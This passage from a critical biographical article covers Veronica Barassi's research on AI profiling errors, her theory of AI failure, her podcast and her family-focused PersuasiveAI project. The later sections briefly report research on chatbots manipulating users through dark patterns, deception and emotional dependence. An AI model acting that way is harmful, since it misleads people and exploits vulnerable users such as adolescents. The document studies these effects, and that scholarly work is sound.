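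Barassi and Di Salvo edited *The Failed Epistemologies of AI*, a special issue of the Annals of the Fondazione Luigi Einaudi. All of the team except Scharenberg wrote an article for it that links the failures of profiling to conflicts over AI ethics among European tech entrepreneurs. Alice Mattoni, who had run the seminars on social movements with Barassi, contributed an article with Luigia Tricase on activists' visions of AI. Di Salvo had issued the call for papers in March 2024 (Di Salvo, 2024). By then the editors were asking about chatbots that invent facts as well as police software that leads to wrongful arrests.

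### From paperwork to profiles

Barassi also wanted to explain why institutions rely on profiles. After David Graeber, her former teacher, died in September 2020, she went back to his work on bureaucracy. In *David Graeber, Bureaucratic Violence, and the Critique of Surveillance Capitalism*, Barassi (2021) recalls that his lack of interest in internet research used to frustrate her when they taught together, and writes that it took her ten years to realise how wrong she had been.

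Barassi starts from a disagreement between Shoshana Zuboff and Graeber about history. Zuboff, who popularized the term "surveillance capitalism", describes a new economic system that began in 2002, when Google learned to profit from the data its users left behind. Graeber saw more continuity. In his account, corporate managers had moved closer to shareholders and finance, and their habits of measurement had spread to schools, science and government. He thought performance reviews and time surveys had already made scoring routine, which prepared society for algorithms.

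Anthropologists have long studied rituals that make something socially true, such as the words that marry a couple. Graeber thought that documents like birth certificates and passports now play much of this role. Barassi argues that machine learning and digital profiles are gradually taking over this role from documents.

She then takes up Graeber's idea of bureaucratic violence. He argued that rules ultimately depend on a threat of force that people no longer notice, and that this lets officials decide about people without understanding them. Those with less power have to do the work of understanding. Graeber's example was women who constantly have to imagine what the man of the house wants, while he doesn't have to imagine anything about them. Barassi extends this argument to automated decisions. She adds that poor people have always had the most contact with this side of bureaucracy, and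 cites Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) as evidence that automation makes it worse.

Some of her evidence comes from the earlier interviews with parents, who told her they felt "belittled, minimized, and invaded by data". Some compared the companies to gossips who draw conclusions about people's lives from scraps of information. These stories, together with cases of bias, convinced her that there is "a fundamental error in algorithms when it comes to human profiling".

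The comparison with paperwork is helpful, but a marriage certificate helps create a marriage, while a prediction that someone will miss loan payments is a guess about a fact and can be wrong. Barassi's point holds where the institution acts on the guess and nobody checks it, because the refused applicant then has to live as a bad risk. Graeber's clerks did not understand people very well either, so his theory explains what forms and algorithms have in common better than it shows that algorithms are worse. To show that they are worse, Barassi relies on studies by others, many of them American, although she designed the Human Error Project partly because so much of the research was about the United States.

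### Toward a theory of AI errors

By 2024, Barassi was writing about generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. She published her argument in *Toward a Theory of AI Errors* (2024), in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. A 2025 post on the blog Ethical Psychology, also titled *Toward a theory of AI errors*, reproduces her abstract and adds a commentary.

Barassi argues that AI failure is a "complex social reality" as well as something to learn from and predict, which is how she says computer scientists see it. Failure depends on the data and the design, but also on inequality, on what companies turn into a product, and on political conflict, so a list of technical causes will be incomplete.

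Barassi then uses a theory of error to identify what these failures have in common. In her view, they come from "erroneous knowledge production", in which someone or something is mischaracterised and pieces of knowledge are wrongly linked. Understanding a failure therefore requires asking what judgements went into the system. She concludes that AI has deep-seated limitations in making sense of social life.

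According to Patra, the team thought that AI safety researchers had no proper theory of failure, and that critical scholars such as Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Meredith Broussard, who write about "glitches", had no theory of error either. The team found one in philosophy, especially Indian philosophy, and combined it with anthropology. A classic example in Indian philosophy is a person who sees a rope in poor light and takes it for a snake. The rope is there, and the person knows what a snake is, but has connected the two wrongly. A data broker who takes a purchase of sugar-free biscuits as a sign of diabetes makes much the same mistake.

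The title refers to making sense of "catastrophic failures" and "the fallacy of generative AI". The commentary at Ethical Psychology connects the first with foundation models, the large general models on which developers build many other products. A flaw in one such model can spread to everything built on it, which could be catastrophic if hospitals or infrastructure depend on it. Barassi had already used "fallacy" in the Human Error Project to mean the failings of profiling systems, rather than a faulty step in an argument. In the article she extends the term to systems that generate content.

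This extension is the weakest part of the theory. The rope and the snake fit profiling well, because a profile is a judgement about a person, but they fit an invented book title less well. A chatbot may invent a title because its developers trained it to write plausible text, even if nobody misjudged anything about society. A test of how often a model makes up facts is also a poor measure of how often a profiling system misjudges people.

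*New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) takes a different approach to these inventions, which developers usually call hallucinations. It borrows the idea of supply and demand from communication research. Supply is how a false statement comes about, for instance through gaps in the data or training towards the wrong goal. Demand is how people interpret the statement and respond to it. This approach is less ambitious than Barassi's theory but easier to use, since a researcher can study the two sides separately.

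Ariso Salgado and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, would drop the word "hallucination" and apply Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between errors and irregularities. For Wittgenstein, an error is a wrong move that still makes sense within the game, such as a slip in a sum. An irregularity is so far outside the game that calling it a mistake explains nothing. If some AI outputs are irregularities, no theory of error, however broad, will cover them.

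Error can also have a more positive meaning. *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (Journal for the History of Knowledge, 2026) draws on the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who turned from physics to biology and medicine and came to see error as part of life. Without errors in copying genes, for example, there would be no evolution. Barassi studies the errors institutions make about people, which are much harder to see as positive.

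### Whether AI errors can be fixed

Barassi put her view most strongly in the 2022 interview with Response-ability.tech, where she said that AI systems will always be biased and that there is "no way to fix them". Her reason was that developers have to teach a system concepts such as "child" and "woman", which differ between cultures and always carry assumptions. In her view, people can only limit the bias and argue about which categories to teach the machines.

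Engineers tend to treat failure as a problem they can break into parts. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, studied several failures of machine learning systems, looking for what developers had left out or got wrong in the inputs, processing and outputs. They identified 28 factors for reconstructing how a failure happened and deciding what to correct.

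The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different errors. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so engineers can count how often a face recognition system gets it wrong, find out which faces cause trouble, and improve it. If Barassi meant that nobody can fix errors of this kind, she was wrong. A system that scores job applicants as "good employees" is different, because people disagree about what a good employee is. With more data, it may predict managers' past ratings more closely, including the prejudices in them.

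Arithmetic also partly supports her view. A system that warns a bank about customers who will miss payments might correctly classify 97 percent of those who will miss a payment and 97 percent of those who will not. In a group of 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom will miss a payment, it would flag 970 of them and 270 people who would have paid, so about 22 percent of its warnings would be false. In a second group of 10,000, only 100 of whom will miss a payment, it would flag 97 of them and 297 people who would have paid, so about 75 percent of its warnings would be false.

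The system treats the groups equally by one standard and very unequally by another. Nobody can make it equal by both as long as its predictions are imperfect and the groups differ in this way. The same applies to a human loan officer, so this is a reason to decide openly which kind of fairness matters most, and only a partial argument against AI.

Attempts to reduce bias can also cause new errors. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of black Vikings and female popes. *AI failure in the Google Gemini Controversy* (Nieto McAvoy and Kidd, 2025) examines the case in Barassi and Di Salvo's special issue. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range would be historically inaccurate. Engineers can correct the Viking pictures, but Google also had to choose how to show "a doctor" or "a family," and it is harder to say what those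 pictures should look like.

Barassi's theory has found some support among scholars of technology and society. Ananny and Hudson (2025), in *Oops*, cite it in their introduction to a collection of essays on error. They add that some errors "may be impossible to correct", because a system cannot be fully separated from the flawed thinking behind it, and because of poor maintenance and unpredictable surroundings. Poor maintenance is an odd reason, since an organisation could spend more on it. They also describe an essay by Eugene Jang on healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software because it makes them money. These companies already understand the error, so a better theory of knowledge would not prevent it.

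*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, notes that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors. This is a problem for tort law, the law of compensation for harm, which often asks whether someone could have foreseen what happened. The paper proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure and requiring developers to keep records of how they built the system. This would address Barassi's complaint about unaccountability more directly than her complaint about bias, because a court can trace a decision to its cause even when nobody agrees on the right category.

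## Present roles and research on AI persuasion, 2024 to 2026

In October 2025 the University of St. Gallen listed Barassi as a full professor holding the Chair of Media and Culture and as Vice-Dean of the School of Humanities and Social Sciences. She was also academic director of the Contextual Studies Programme, which lets students of subjects such as business and economics take courses in other fields. By July 2026 the university also listed her as director at the Institute for Media and Communications Management, which houses her chair. The institute's website did not mention the vice-deanship that summer, but she may still hold it, since the site covers her work at the institute rather than her posts in the school.

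She has been a visiting professor at the University of Münster since 2018, and in August 2026 the university's *Prof. Dr. Veronica Barassi* listed her as a lecturer at its Professional School. In 2021 she held a visiting post at Loughborough University's Institute for Advanced Studies, whose theme that year was "AI: Facts, Fictions, Futures", according to the university's *Professor Veronica Barassi*. She was a visiting professor in Turin in 2024.

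Her teaching on AI includes a bachelor's course on data cultures and a master's course called "Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in the Algorithmic Society". She also teaches an online course on responsible digital transformation with five other universities, including ESADE in Spain and Hitotsubashi in Japan, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Media & Culture*. She has designed and taught modules on AI ethics for business executives.

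Much of her advisory work is about children. She has worked with Save the Children, the Italian association of paediatricians and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. In 2019 the Irish government invited her to discuss AI ethics at its Digital Summit. She also consults for companies, which the university does not name. In an undated profile, Barassi says she both writes and campaigns about the effects of AI on civic rights and democracy.

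### Machines That Fail Us

Barassi's team also made "Machines That Fail Us", a podcast about the Human Error Project for people without a background in the subject. Philip Di Salvo hosted both seasons, which had five episodes each. The first ran from March to July 2024, with a grant from Agora, a Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) scheme for bringing research to the public. The second ran from January to July 2025, with support from the university's communications department, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Machines that fail us*.

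The first season covered topics close to the project. Di Salvo interviewed Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* about how journalists cover AI, and Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland about discrimination. The second season went well beyond profiling, with guests including Craig Silverman on disinformation, Adio Dinika on the hidden workers behind AI systems, and Noman Bashir on AI's environmental footprint.

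In the first episode, Barassi and her colleagues presented their own research and argued that AI errors are "not mere technical glitches" and are connected to problems society already has (University of St. Gallen, *Machines That Fail Us #1*, 2024).

On 24 June 2024 the team held a public conference with the same title as the podcast. It marked the end of the project, according to The Human Error Project's *When machines fail us*. The speakers' examples included Robin Pocornie, a black student who took an online exam at VU University Amsterdam during the pandemic. The anti-cheating software could not find her face, and she had to shine a lamp at herself throughout the exam. The University of St. Gallen's *When Machines Fail Us* (2024) attributes this to the software having mostly dealt with white people. That is plausible, but one student's experience cannot confirm it, since a poor camera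 or weak lighting can also make such software fail.

Barassi told the conference that technologies can be wrong and that "we cannot rely on them". The second claim is too sweeping as a general rule, because people reasonably rely on many imperfect tools when they know roughly how often and in what way they fail. The claim applies better to the exam software, because Pocornie had no alternative and had to deal with the failure herself.

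The other speakers wanted different remedies. Stefania Milan, who studies data and society at the University of Amsterdam, called for firm regulation, ethical guidelines and more public awareness. The entrepreneur Lorna Goulden thought more technology could help, such as tools that give people control over their data. Luca Zorloni, a journalist at *Wired*, wanted the law to require companies to publish algorithms that strongly influence public life.

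### From errors to influence

Barassi also asked at the conference what using AI does to "our own human judgment". Her work on profiling had dealt with the inferences machines make about people. Her group's next research stream, PersuasiveAI Futures, took up the question about judgment by studying what people come to believe, feel or do after dealing with machines.

The group studies *AI persuasion*, or how AI systems influence beliefs, attitudes, relationships and behaviour through adaptive communication, such as when a chatbot changes its answers to suit the person it is talking to. The University of St. Gallen's *PersuasiveAI Futures* divides the subject into three dimensions.

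In the interpersonal dimension, the researchers want to know how people experience AI as a social actor and how it changes their relationships with others. In a family, they could ask whether a girl who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend still tells her mother.

The cultural dimension is about knowledge, including how people deal with misinformation, bias and errors. One example is what a family does, and whom they believe, when a chatbot contradicts a parent or teacher.

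The technical dimension is about design. It covers emotional profiling, in which a system infers how someone feels, and "dark patterns", tricks that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. A researcher could ask whether a teenager whose chatbot keeps asking follow-up questions sees this as friendliness or as a way to keep him using the app.

This is a much broader idea of persuasion than some researchers use. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for changing people's minds with reasons they can inspect and reject, and calls it manipulation when someone bypasses that process through deception. Barassi's group includes both, as well as emotional attachment. That suits family life, where a teenager may take a chatbot's advice because the advice is right, because the chatbot flatters him or because he is fond of it.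 But the researchers will need to distinguish these in their results, because a parent or regulator should respond differently to good advice and to deception.

### Why study everyday life?

The group argues that the debate about AI influence focuses on risks, such as manipulation and the misuse of data, and on how companies design the technology. It says the debate lacks a close look at how people live with this influence.

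Experiments have provided strong evidence that AI can persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants that compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the human experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could match an AI only if it had to write at human speed and length, which suggests that its advantage came from giving more information more quickly.

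Simon warns that this ability may be hard to turn into real influence outside such tests. One result from Hackenburg and colleagues counts against the strongest version of that view: AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But a single conversation about a donation is very different from years of using a chatbot at home, where parents, friends and teachers also have influence. Barassi's project could help show how much influence AI has in that setting.

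Barassi's group slightly overstates the gap in research. Other researchers have interviewed parents about AI companions and surveyed Danish high school students about loneliness and chatbots. Observing whole families over a long period would still add to this work, because interviews capture only what people remember and are willing to tell a stranger, and surveys cover only what researchers thought to ask.

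The group expects to find that people resist and adapt to AI influence and "develop their own cultures of AI safety". AI safety usually means the work of developers, researchers and governments to prevent harm from AI. The group has not formally defined "cultures of AI safety", but the phrase appears to mean the habits and shared rules that people develop for themselves. For example, a family might agree to check a chatbot's medical advice with a doctor, or friends might warn each other about an app that makes people feel guilty for leaving. This continues Barassi's interest in tactics, which goes back to the Milan activists who removed name tags from their photographs on Facebook.

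A habit can make people feel safe without protecting them. Parents may ban one companion app while their son has the same conversations with the general chatbot he uses for homework. To find out whether a family's rules work, the researchers would have to study what happens to the family as well as what its members believe. People who are worried about Facebook can explain why, but someone persuaded by a chatbot may think he reached the opinion by himself, a problem Barassi did not have with the activists.

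### Families with teenagers in four countries

The first project in the stream, *Persuasive Machines: Communicative AI, Adolescents and the Dynamics of AI Influence in Family Life*, began on 1 September 2026, according to the University of St. Gallen's *New SNSF-Project at HSG explores AI persuasion in family life* (2026). The SNSF is funding it until August 2030, and it has no findings yet.

The researchers will study adolescents aged 13 to 18 and their families in Switzerland, Germany, France and Italy. "Communicative AI" here includes chatbots, virtual assistants and writing tools. The method is multi-sited ethnography, in which researchers follow the same subject in several places instead of studying one community. In *Two Fully Funded PhD Positions*, the University of St. Gallen advertised for two doctoral students who could spend long periods in Berlin, Paris or Milan and spoke German,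 French or Italian. If each student works in one city, the rest of the team will have to cover the third city and the Swiss families.

Barassi supervises both students. She has said that someone who directs an institute can no longer spend a year in the field, so the grant lets her run a long ethnography without doing most of it herself. The age group is also new for her. In her earlier family study, she mainly interviewed parents of children aged 13 or younger. Teenagers can speak for themselves and may well describe their chatbots differently than their parents would.

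The team will be able to compare families across four countries, but the comparisons will be limited because families in Berlin and Milan may differ in income, schooling or which parents agreed to let a researcher in, as well as in national culture. Families who already worry about AI may be especially keen to take part. The technology will also change a great deal before 2030, which will let the team watch families adapt to new systems but make it harder to tell whether a teenager's behaviour changed because he grew older or because the chatbot changed.

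### An experiment with 284 pairs of parents and adolescents

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied the same subject with a very different method, an experiment. For *I am here for you*, they recruited 284 parent-child pairs online in the United States, with children aged 11 to 15. All participants read, in random order, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored the student's ideas for a project. In one, the chatbot used a "relational" style, with phrases such as "I care" and "I've got your back". In the other, it used a "transparent" style, telling the student that AI does not experience feelings and giving advice in a more neutral tone.

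They then asked the adolescents which chatbot they would prefer for themselves, and the parents which they would prefer for their child.

| Preference | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational style | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent style | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or did not want to chat with either one. That group included 31 adolescents, so closer to 60 percent of all adolescents chose the relational style. It was still by far their most common choice, and about half of all parents chose it too.

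The adolescents also rated the relational chatbot as more human-like, more trustworthy and emotionally closer. Closeness averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale for the relational chatbot and 2.83 for the transparent one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher on helpfulness, a larger gap than the 0.31-point difference in trust that the researchers counted as significant.

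The adolescents who preferred the relational style had more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style, and their parents reported poorer family relationships. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so these comparisons depend on a small group. They also don't establish cause. Anxious teenagers may look for a warm chatbot, talking to one may make them more anxious, or something else may explain both.

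Everyone read the same two conversations in random order, so the experiment is good evidence that the wording affected the ratings. It is less clear which part of the wording mattered, because the relational chatbot was warmer, gave more praise, and left out any reminder that it had no feelings. Kim and colleagues did not test a chatbot that was both warm and open about being a machine, which might have appealed to both parents and children.

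The participants also only read the conversations. Someone who likes a chatbot's tone for a few minutes may find it irritating after a month, or may come to depend on it. Barassi's team could follow a teenager long enough to see which happens, and learn whether the parents know about the conversations and what they do when they find out. It could also compare a mother's account of the family with her daughter's, whereas Kim and colleagues relied on parents alone to rate family relationships.

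But an ethnographer cannot compare the same family over the same period with and without a warm chatbot. If a girl becomes withdrawn during the fieldwork, her chatbot may be the cause, or she may have turned to it because she was already lonely. A study of a few families also cannot show how common a problem is. A teenager who is hiding a chatbot from her parents may hide it from the researcher too, or behave differently while the researcher is there.

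### Regulation and AI risk

Barassi's group wants its findings to inform AI regulation and digital literacy programmes across Europe. It accepts that AI systems can encourage emotional dependence, spread misinformation and sometimes contribute to delusional thinking. In describing the stream and the project, the group takes no position on particular laws, age limits for chatbots or whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

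The group also planned to launch a PersuasiveAI Futures Network in winter 2026, for researchers, policymakers, civil society and industry. Industry could be especially useful to an ethnographic project because companies hold records of how long teenagers talk to chatbots and how often they return, which a researcher cannot see by visiting a few homes.
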